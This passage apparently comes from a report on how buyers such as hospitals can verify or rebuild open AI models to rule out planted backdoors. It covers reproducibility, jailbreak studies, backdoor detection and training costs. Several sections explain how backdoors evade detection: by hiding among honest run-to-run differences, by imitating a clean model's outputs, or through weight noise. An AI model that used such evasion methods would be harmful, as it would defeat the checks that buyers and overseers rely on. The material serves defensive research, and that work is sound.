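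The OSI replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that even the creators of AI systems struggle to repeat their training reliably. The second point is weaker now that DeepSeek has described bitwise-reproducible training of a very large model. There is also a gap in enforcement, because the OSI says it will review only legal documents, while Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that the standard needs a process for checking individual systems as well as licences. OSI volunteers tested existing models against the definition and passed Pythia, an earlier OLMo, two LLM360 models and Google's T5, but the OSI says these results are not certifications. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

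### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla looked at sixteen open releases in August 2026 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none shipped "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for".

Fully open models do exist, despite Mozilla's result. Mozilla's headline describes the sixteen models only as "notable", and the report generally uses "open" for any model with downloadable weights. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model's weights, data and training code. Mozilla either left the fully open models out of its sample or applied a stricter test than the OSI's volunteers did. The criteria printed beside the result do not show which, because they are the ten points of the OSI's older definition for ordinary software, and none of them mentions training data. The finding is probably fairly accurate for prominent open-weight models,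 which are the ones a hospital is most likely to consider.

Mozilla has also argued against treating openness as a yes-or-no question. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Mozilla president Mark Surman describes a framework that rates data, code, weights and documentation separately. A buyer planning a rebuild needs this detail because one missing item can prevent an exact rerun.

### Why data is withheld or disappears

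Sharing a dataset carries more legal risk than training on it. The OSI points out that laws that permit training often protect copyright by restricting resharing, and that privacy rules cover material such as health records. Because the rules, and even the boundaries of the public domain, vary by country, a developer may be confident that its own use of a text is lawful but unable to promise the same to a user elsewhere. Open projects face this uncertainty too, and OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* states that listing a dataset is not a judgment that it is legally suitable for training or release.

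Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, gives a less charitable explanation in *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026). He thinks that companies acquired training data illegally and keep it secret because they do not believe their own claims of fair use. He dismisses the other reasons they give, competition and safety, as excuses. Secrecy alone is poor evidence of guilt, because it would benefit a company with a lawful dataset that took years to assemble as well as a company that expects to be sued.

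Data also disappears after release. Website owners delete pages, rewrite them or start to forbid scraping, and a host may withdraw a dataset after a copyright complaint. Prelude's training mix draws on nine named collections, including some from other developers. Unless OpenEuroLLM keeps its own copy of the final mix online, a rebuild will depend on all nine staying available and unchanged.

### What links and hashes can restore

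A developer that cannot share its documents can publish a link to each one, a hash of each one, or both. A link retrieves whatever is at that address today, which may not be the original text. Anyone with the hash can check whether it is, but they cannot recover a missing document from its hash.

Suppose a developer publishes links and hashes for a million web pages. A year later, 900,000 pages still match, 60,000 have changed and 40,000 are gone. The hashes identify exactly which 100,000 documents no longer match, but the rebuilder cannot recover most of the originals. The training run can't be repeated exactly past the first missing document. A replacement model trained on the remaining 90% might be almost as good as the original, unless the lost pages were the main source on some subject.

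The hashes still protect the rebuilder if somebody has taken over an abandoned web address and planted new text there, because the new text will not match the hash. But harmless changes also break the match. A hash of the whole page will not match if the site displays a new advertisement, and a hash of the extracted text will not match if the rebuilder's extraction program treats a line break differently. Links to a fixed archive such as Common Crawl avoid most of these problems as long as the archive keeps the pages.

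Hashes of private documents help with replay but not with vetting. An outsider who already has a document can confirm that it was in the corpus, but cannot read the others to look for poisoned examples.

### The case for publishing everything

Recht compares open weights to an executable file, which no programmer would call open source. He wants developers to open the weights, code, data and process, and knows of only two initiatives committed to this, Marin and Ai2. Apertus arguably qualifies too, as does Prelude, which appeared several weeks after he wrote. He argues that machine learning advanced quickly when researchers shared datasets, code and benchmarks, and that this sharing also allowed reasonable auditing. He predicts that if a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 existed, outsiders would soon learn to train it a thousand times more efficiently and would audit it well enough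 to deploy it safely. The prediction about auditing assumes that people would do the work, which few do even for ordinary software.

Ai2's reasons are more practical. It argues that many changes to a model have to be made partway through its development, which final weights alone do not allow. It also says that outside researchers have used its releases to uncover unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. These examples show what full access makes possible, but they come from Ai2 itself, and none involves a fault planted on purpose.

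Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads. This concentration strengthens the case for independent rebuilds, because a backdoor in one of these models could reach many users and a rebuild could reassure them.

Recht thinks computing power is the hardest thing for open projects to obtain, harder than people or data, and suggests a large collaboration to donate and share idle machines. Such a collaboration might produce a fully open model, but the donated machines would have many types of GPU, making an exact rerun very difficult.

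## Comparing a rebuilt model with the original

A rerun rarely reproduces the supplier's exact weights, even when the supplier is honest, so a hospital needs to know how much runs by an honest supplier differ from one another, and whether the supplied model differs from them by more than that. The answer depends on whether the hospital compares average test scores, weights or individual outputs, because two models with almost the same average test score can have very different weights and disagree about many individual inputs.

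### Rerunning a DataDecide model

DataDecide, a suite of open models from Ai2, includes three one-billion-parameter models for each of 25 training corpora. The three models differ only in their seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these models' training runs twice, using its original seed. Each rerun used 100 billion tokens and took about four days on eight H200 GPUs.

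Ai2 had not published a file of training settings, so the researchers reconstructed them from Ai2's training scripts and an old version of its code. They could not match Ai2's GPU type or the exact library versions in its software image.

Someone rebuilding a model can check the starting weights before training. In one experiment, the right seed exactly reproduced the released starting weights in all 99 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the model. The other seeds tested matched only the tensors that start as all ones in every run. This check takes almost no computation, but it works only if the supplier has published the starting weights.

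They checked the data order using the same memorisation effect as Choi and colleagues. They reconstructed the order each seed should give, then tested it on smaller released models from the same suite. Each model had a clearly lower loss on the batches that its own order placed just before the checkpoint than on the batches that any other order placed there.

### Weights

Runs with identical starting weights, data and code diverged at the first step. In a short test with three runs, at least 93 of the 99 tensors differed after that step, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. At the end of training, the distance between each full rerun and the original was 94.4% of the distance between two released models with different seeds.

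The first rerun's weights still faintly resembled the original's. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.11, compared with 0.0004 for models trained with different seeds. This resemblance might help to confirm which seed a supplier used, but it is much too weak to reveal tampering.

Weights are far more informative when two short runs start from the same trained model. Chang and colleagues also repeated Ai2's post-training of another model, OLMo 2 1B. After the first stage, their weights were 4,955 units from Ai2's, although two of their own runs with different seeds were only 42.6 apart. The gap showed that they had started from a different checkpoint than Ai2 had. Later they ran the last stage from Ai2's intermediate model and finished 1.72 units from Ai2's result. Two of their own runs with identical settings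 differed by 1.67, so an honest repeat could not have been expected to get much closer.

A buyer who trusts the base model could check a supplier's fine-tuning in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of backdoor triggers by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of clean fine-tunes of the same base. A rebuild has no shared base for this comparison. The method worked on models of up to half a billion parameters, but it initially gave false alarms for clean models trained at a different learning rate, and an attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor.

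### Average scores

Chang and colleagues planned to accept their reconstructed settings if a small trial run came within 1% of the released run's results on eleven sets of held-out text. The results differed by up to 4.7%. But when they trained a second trial model with the same seed and settings, it differed from the first by a similar amount or more, so the 1% limit was tighter than the normal variation between runs. A buyer who chose such a limit in advance could have wrongly accused an honest supplier.

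For the full-size reruns, they measured the normal variation instead. If the three released runs have an average result m, and single runs have a standard deviation σ, then a rerun with result x gets the score

z = |x − m| / (σ√(4/3))

The factor of 4/3 accounts for chance variation in both the new run and the average of the three old runs (σ² + σ²/3). The researchers estimated σ from all 25 corpora and accepted any z up to 2. Both same-seed reruns passed, with every z below 0.5.

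Passing this check is weak evidence against a backdoor. For the average of ten benchmarks, σ was 0.58 percentage points, so a model could be 1.3 points from the average and still pass. The backdoor that Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted through training data reduced their image classifier's accuracy by far less than that.

Other groups have trained the same model several times, which gives further measures of normal variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. Scores on single benchmarks can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting weights changed.

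*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection of this kind. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but two of the ten 410-million-parameter models were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss during training. Nobody had tampered with them, so an honest supplier's model can also look abnormal.

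### Behaviour on individual prompts

Models with similar accuracy often get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of models that differed only in their seed. Agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Chang and colleagues looked at safety behaviour. They gave every base model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and repeated it with different seeds. They then tried 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave each model a list of 3,212 rates, showing how often each jailbreak worked.

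The researchers then calculated the correlation between the lists of two models, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models below 1. To correct for this, they estimated how reliable each list was by comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. If r is the raw correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two reliabilities, the corrected correlation is

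r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.94 raised a raw correlation of 0.77 to about 0.81. The table gives the corrected averages for the corpus used in the reruns.

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

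Repeating the run from its own seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between a different run and the same run. Moving from Ai2's machines to the researchers' own made no detectable difference, and neither did sharing only the starting weights or only the data order. Which jailbreaks worked depended much more on the particular run than on the data. Across all 25 corpora, models from different seeds correlated at 0.811, and models from different corpora at 0.779.

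The automated judge seems to have overestimated the average success rate, putting it at 53%, while a correction based on human labels put it at 28%. When the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, they still found that models from the same run agreed more, although the size of the difference was uncertain. The small benefit of sharing a seed disappeared on harmless prompts, where same-seed runs agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds.

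### Why a rebuild needs its own safety tests

A hospital that rebuilds a model cannot rely on safety tests of the original, even if it uses the same data, code and seed. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, standard texts into which an attacker inserts a harmful request. The same template was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A supplier's list of known jailbreaks is still a useful place to start, but the rebuilt model may resist some of them and be vulnerable to others that are not on the list.

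The same differences can help a buyer trace where a model came from. The researchers took one model from each of 75 pretraining runs and tried to match it to a second model from the same run, using only their lists of success rates. They succeeded every time, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough in 98% of cases. If a supplier says it built its assistant on a particular public base model, a buyer could post-train that model in the same way and compare the lists. The researchers tested this method only on models with the same post-training recipe. The method can't confirm that a rebuild matches the original, because a rebuild is a new run.

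### Testing whether a difference is normal

A statistical test for whether two models are identical is of little use for a rebuild. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for people who use a model through a hosting company. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the hosted model and a trusted copy, then checks whether answers differ more between the two sources than within one source. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median chance of 77.4% of detecting changes such as storing the weights less precisely. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services tested that offered Llama models.

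An honest rebuild would fail this test too, given enough answers, because its outputs do differ from the original's. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data with different seeds. The models had similar benchmark scores, but a classifier trained on about a million texts from each identified the source of a new text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

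The hospital should instead test whether the supplied model is further from its rebuilds than the rebuilds are from one another. Suppose it makes k rebuilds with fresh seeds and calculates each model's average distance from all the others. If the supplied model came from the same honest process, it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the most distant, the same as every other model. If the hospital made three rebuilds and rejected the supplied model whenever it was the most distant, it would wrongly reject an honest supplier's model 25% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 19 rebuilds. The formula that Chang and colleagues used needs fewer, but it relies on an estimate of the usual spread, taken from other corpora, and on assumptions about the shape of that spread.

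### Mystery shopping

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested a version of this approach on image classifiers. They imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer of a company that trains models to order. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, so it knows how an honestly trained model should turn out. The company cannot guarantee identical weights, and a dishonest company could use this to add a backdoor.

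The study covers semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural kind of image that has nothing to do with the task. For example, a classifier for animals and vehicles might label pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority proceeds as follows:

1. On trusted machines, it trains 14 clean models with different seeds and 14 models with backdoors of its own choosing.
2. It shows the same images to two models and compares their logits, the raw scores they give each class. If the two lists of logits are z₁ and z₂, the distance for one image is 1 − (z₁·z₂)/(|z₁||z₂|). The distance between the models is the standard deviation of these values over all the images.
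3. It gives each model a score equal to its median distance from the clean models.
4. It picks the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models, and rejects the company's model if its score is higher.

The researchers report accuracy as J, the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models accepted, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. With 28 models, a J of 0.86 means 26 were classified correctly. They tried several sets of images for the comparison, and the last column of the table shows the best result.

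| Dataset | J with ordinary test images | Best J with any images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette (larger photographs in ten classes) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds) | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| VGGFace2 (faces of 100 people) | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The results improved when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it. At one strength of alteration, J reached 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, though the true value could be as low as 0.80 because each test used only 28 models. K-Arm, an existing detector that looks for small trigger patterns, scored at most 0.36 on these two datasets.

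A company that knows the method can make its backdoor harder to find by training the backdoored model to imitate a clean model's logits on ordinary images. One test included 25 clean models and 25 backdoored ones, 15 of which were trained this way. With ordinary test images, J fell to 0.39. It rose to 0.68 with new images generated for each suspect model, and to 0.72 with 180 reference models, which means 43 of the 50 models were classified correctly. The program that generates the images looks for ones that the model confidently puts in a class but represents internally very differently from normal members of that class. For one backdoored model, it produced fruit-like pictures that the model labelled as horses. On faces, the same technique scored only 0.07 against ordinary backdoors.

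Honest deviations from the agreed training procedure can also cause false alarms, for instance if the company makes fewer passes through the data. Training the reference models takes about a hundred times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse them for as long as the test task stays secret.

A bigger limitation for the hospital is that mystery shopping tests the company, not the model the hospital will use. The company might train honestly for a customer it suspects of being an inspector and cheat the next one. The hospital could apply the method to its own supplier's model only if it had the supplier's data and recipe, and Berta and colleagues say the method does not suit services based on private data.

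### How a small backdoor can hide

Suppose the hospital compares the supplied model with a rebuild on a million prompts, and training runs without tampering give substantially different answers to 5% of them. The hospital will find about 50,000 differences. If one prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor adds one more. The total looks normal, and the hospital would have to read through tens of thousands of harmless differences to find the one caused by the backdoor.

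Honest runs may also vary most on the kind of text an attacker would choose for a trigger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of small Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, their predictions ended up less alike than before training. This is only indirect evidence about triggers, because the researchers sorted their results by the predicted token and not by the preceding text, where a trigger would appear.

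Larger models might differ less between training runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that their larger models became more alike late in training, while the smallest did not. Suzuki and colleagues found that models became harder to tell apart as training continued to a trillion tokens. The trend with model size is less clear for jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that jailbreak results from models with different seeds correlated at 0.784 with 150 million parameters, 0.770 with 300 million and 0.814 with one billion.

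The DataDecide reruns and the mystery-shopping study both involved models far below frontier size, and there is little data on larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that another group trained with different seeds, but that group had not released the checkpoints.

Neither study tested a backdoor whose maker had measured how much honest training runs differ and trained the model to stay within that range. Chang and colleagues planted no backdoors. The evasive models in the study by Berta and colleagues came closest, but they were trained to imitate a single clean model on ordinary images, not on the specially generated images used to detect many of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes a related method that hides a backdoor in an image classifier by adding random noise to the weights. Three detectors could not reliably distinguish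 the result from a clean model with the same noise. A large supplier could probably measure the variation among honest runs better than its customers can, because it can afford more runs.

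## What it costs to reproduce a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model, such as a general-purpose language model, that people adapt to many uses. How many times a buyer can afford to rebuild one depends mainly on its size and the amount of training text.

### Six operations per weight per token

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Training one takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

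operations, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters), D is the number of training tokens, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per token. The backward pass takes about four more, because the program has to calculate how the loss depends on each layer's weights and also on the layer's inputs. The rule gives a slight underestimate, since it leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which take more work in longer texts.

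OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B has nine billion weights and trained on about ten trillion tokens:

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 5.4 × 10²³ operations

If a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 5.4 × 10²³ operations takes 1.35 billion seconds of GPU time, or 375,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $750,000.

Measured speeds are somewhat lower. Ai2 reports that each of its H100 GPUs processed 7,700 tokens a second when training the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and 1,960 a second for the 32-billion-parameter version. Under the rule, these speeds correspond to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At the smaller model's speed, a run the size of Prelude's would take about 465,000 GPU-hours and cost $930,000. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, it would take 19 days.

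The price of $2 an hour is the one Ai2 assumed in its late-2025 report. It may not fall, since the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *AI scaling* in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. At $4 an hour, every dollar figure here would double.

Replacing a supplied model takes only one rebuild, but checking it with the ranking test takes 19 to keep false alarms to 5%. For a model of Prelude's size, those 19 rebuilds would cost about $18 million.

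### What developers have reported

The table applies the rule to models of several sizes. Where a developer has not published GPU-hours, the estimate uses the Olmo 3 speeds.

| Model | Operations under the rule | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, 8.8 billion tokens | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6 (estimate) | $11 | One run at full speed |
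| DataDecide, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁰ | 770 | $1,500 | One pretraining run |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 214,000 (estimate) | $430,000 | Pretraining at full speed |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 million | $2.75 million | Pretraining and post-training, with crashes and repeated trials, but not development of the recipe |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | Unknown | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | Unclear |
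| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million (estimate) | $3.7 million | Pretraining at full speed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 million (estimate) | $14 million | Pretraining at full speed |

The DataDecide figure comes from actual four-day reruns by outside researchers, Chang and colleagues. They used H200 GPUs, which may cost more to rent than H100s. The GPT-2 estimate is probably too low, because such a small model would not use a modern GPU's full capacity.

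The estimates for DeepSeek are rougher. Its models are mixtures of experts, so the rule has to count only the parameters active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the Pro model activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, and Flash activates 13 billion of its 284 billion. Moving tokens between experts on different GPUs slows training, while number formats smaller than 16 bits speed it up, so the true cost could be well above or below the estimate.

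A total in GPU-hours means little on its own, as the figure for gpt-oss shows. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for this open-weight model from OpenAI, which uses only about five billion parameters per token. At Olmo's speed, those hours would be enough to train it on 95 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used. Either OpenAI's run was much less efficient than Ai2's, or OpenAI spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning and other work that the rule does not cover.

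### What the rule leaves out

Ai2's breakdown for Olmo 3 32B gives a partial measure of the gap between the rule's estimate and the actual cost. At the full reported speed, the main pretraining phase of 5.5 trillion tokens would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. Crashes and other engineering problems raised that by 25%, to about 977,000.

Post-training took another nine days on the cluster. Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel for the supervised stage, repeated the search in the next stage, and lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability. The total of $2.75 million is 1.8 times the rule's estimate for the main phase alone. With proportional overheads, the GPU bill for a Prelude-sized model would rise from $930,000 to about $1.6 million. Ai2's later three-week extension of the reinforcement learning would add about $226,000 at the same price.

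Somebody repeating Ai2's recipe could skip some of this, since Ai2 has already found the best learning rates. They could also skip developing the recipe, which Ai2 did on models of up to seven billion parameters and did not count in the total. They would still have crashes, and an exact rerun would add the overhead of deterministic kernels.

Preparing the data takes work too. Ai2 removed duplicates from a corpus of trillions of tokens and converted scientific PDFs into text, including 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each. A buyer can download the result for free, but then has to trust Ai2's processing. Ai2 also trained its reasoning model on synthetic examples containing reasoning written by other models. The bill does not include the computation those models used, and a buyer who didn't want to rely on their outputs would have to find a substitute.

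Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of what a model can do, but the 6 × N × D estimate leaves it out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A buyer who repeated only the pretraining would miss those gains.

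Staff may cost more than the GPUs. The Olmo 3 report has more than 60 authors, about 30 of them core contributors. If 30 people worked for a year at a total cost of $200,000 each, they would cost $6 million, over twice the GPU bill. Rebuilding a model from a published recipe takes fewer people, but they must be able to keep a thousand GPUs running together for weeks.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

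At Olmo 3 32B's training speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 74 million GPU-hours and cost about $148 million. It would take more than eight years on Olmo's cluster of 1,024 GPUs, but a cluster of 100,000 could finish it in a month.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some of these models advanced the frontier, that some used considerably less computation, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much the company used. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

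Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more compute. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" doesn't rule this out, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5.0. That figure is an outsider's guess, and at the prices used here it would cost about $440 million.

A buyer with $148 million might not be able to match a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and it keeps most of its methods secret. A buyer using public methods would probably need more computation to reach the same level, and would also lack Anthropic's data.

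### Falling costs and a moving frontier

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better training methods and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as this decline. A new method that achieves the same result with half the computation doubles efficiency.

Estimates vary widely for how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. The standard estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training and counts only the models that reached each level of capability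 with the least computation so far.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a result that takes $148 million of GPU time today, if GPU prices stay the same.

| Yearly fall in computation | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $49 million | $16 million |
| 6 times | $25 million | $4.1 million |
| 16 times | $9 million | $580,000 |
| 60 times | $2.5 million | $41,000 |

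The bottom row is a doubtful forecast for a buyer. MIRI's method follows whichever developer is most efficient at the time, and a hospital or a public consortium may be far behind that developer. A small model can also get much of its ability from text that a larger model wrote, and the small model's total doesn't include the larger model's computation. A buyer who is rebuilding to avoid untrusted models cannot use such text freely. MIRI also relies on Epoch AI's estimates of training computation, and McCandlish's statement suggests that outside estimates for at least one major developer have been too high. Some methods may save computation only in very large runs, which would help frontier developers more than anyone rebuilding a small model.

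Even the slowest of these rates would make today's models much cheaper to match within two years, but a buyer who waited that long would get a model behind the frontier. Epoch AI has found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and its o3 scored 147 seven months later.

### How much capability a buyer gives up

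Fully open models are the most natural ones to rebuild, and some perform close to open-weight models of the same size. Ai2 compared Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, its reasoning model from December 2025, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, from April 2025. Olmo scored higher on a difficult mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), but lower on programming problems (83.3 against 90.2) and advanced science questions (57.5 against 67.3). It trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen.

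The results on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, are less encouraging for the hospital. Among the larger base models that Ai2 tested, the best fully open one was OLMo 2 32B, which scored 62.2, compared with 68.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 72.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Olmo 3 32B scored only 53.8, although it was far better than OLMo 2 32B at mathematics and programming. But a fully open model, LLM360's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2, had the highest average in mathematics of all twelve models.

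The leading open-weight models are much larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about nine times as much computation for pretraining as Olmo 3 32B, and about 18 times as much as Prelude 9B. By DeepSeek's own evaluation, V4-Pro was still three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. Somebody who chose Olmo 3.1 in December 2026 would be using a year-old model. When it was released, it matched a competitor of the same size that was then eight months old. It is therefore probably well over a year behind the best closed models, though the gap depends on the task.

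Ai2 sees this as a threat to fully open development, which it thinks must offer competitive performance, not just copies of models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap matters less to a buyer with a narrow task. A hospital that needs accurate summaries of patient records does not need a model that is good at competition mathematics, and it can test whether a smaller model is good enough.

### Can pooled funding close the gap?

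A Prelude-sized run, at $930,000, would cost each of OpenEuroLLM's 20 members less than $50,000 if they split it evenly. A group of governments could plausibly pay even the $14 million for a run on the scale of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A pool of donated machines like the one Recht proposes could in principle draw on plenty of computing power outside the companies that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million working H100s at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million. Google and Meta own many of the rest, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would need all 16 million for only about five hours.

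Others expect rebuilding to stay confined to smaller models, and Hatta would start with those. The largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI reports that the largest computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would cost $2.2 billion at the prices used here. If a consortium took two years to raise the money and get the machines to copy today's best model, its copy would be well behind the newest models when it was finished.

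The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models. Published costs support the optimists for models trained with up to roughly 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used. Beyond that, secret methods and data are at least as serious an obstacle as money, and a public consortium cannot obtain them by renting more GPUs.

### What the cheaper routes cost

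Distillation and partial resets save computation mainly by using fewer tokens. In logit distillation, the student trains as usual, but the teacher also has to process every token. It needs only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so the total is

6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

When the teacher and student are the same size, distillation takes a third more compute per token than ordinary training, so distilling on all ten trillion tokens would take more compute than rebuilding the model. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists and the student can learn from far less text. In sequence distillation, the teacher generates the text once and the student can reuse it, but generating text token by token usually uses less of a GPU's capacity than training does.

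DeepSeek also uses distillation at the end of post-training to combine several specialist models into one. The student has already gone through full pretraining, so DeepSeek's success does not show that distillation can replace pretraining.

When a buyer retrains only some layers, the compute saved depends on where those layers are. Suppose the buyer retrains a quarter of the network and freezes the rest. Every token still has to pass through all the layers, which takes 2N operations. If the retrained layers are the last ones, the backward pass can stop after them and adds only N, for a total of 3N instead of the 6N needed to retrain the whole network. If they are the first ones, the backward pass has to go through the frozen layers to reach them, and the total is about 4.5N.

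The table applies this to a nine-billion-parameter model, at the speed of Olmo 3 7B. The token counts for the cheaper routes are assumptions.

| Route | Tokens | Cost | Share of a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 10 trillion | $930,000 | 100% |
| Distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher | 1 trillion | $203,000 | 22% |
| Distillation from a nine-billion-parameter teacher | 1 trillion | $124,000 | 13% |
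| Retraining all the weights | 200 billion | $19,000 | 2% |
| Retraining the last quarter of the layers | 200 billion | $9,000 | 1% |

*Buy versus Build an LLM* lists two models that SEA-LION, a project that adapts models to Southeast Asian languages, made by continuing to train supplied models on about 200 billion tokens. Its 70-billion-parameter version of Llama took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $152,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. For a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the guide gives 1,350 GPU-hours on eight H100s. Each GPU would have had to work about seven times as fast as Ai2's did, so the figure is probably the running time in hours. Multiplying it by eight gives 10,800 GPU-hours, or about $22,000, which is close to the table's estimate.

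SEA-LION's training started from the supplied weights without resetting any of them. Its costs show that a hospital group can afford a second round of training, but a network with randomised layers may need more text to recover its abilities.

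## Resetting and retraining part of a supplied network

A buyer who chooses a partial reset has to decide which of the supplied weights to discard. A deep network passes data through a stack of layers. The early layers tend to pick out general features, such as edges in a photograph or common patterns of wording, and the later layers combine these features for a particular task. Learning good general features takes a great deal of data, so the usual method keeps the early layers and replaces the later ones:

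1. Choose a layer at which to cut the network.
2. Replace every weight after the cut with a random number.
3. Train on vetted data, adjusting either the new weights alone or the whole network.
4. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs. If it has fallen too far, use more data or reset fewer layers.

Resetting the network from an earlier layer onward removes more of the attacker's weights but leaves more to relearn. Freezing the retained layers (keeping their weights unchanged during retraining) saves computation and preserves what those layers can do, including anything the attacker trained into them. The hospital can measure the accuracy it loses but not the attack success rate, because it does not know the trigger. Researchers can measure both because they plant the backdoors themselves.

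### Fine-tuning without a reset

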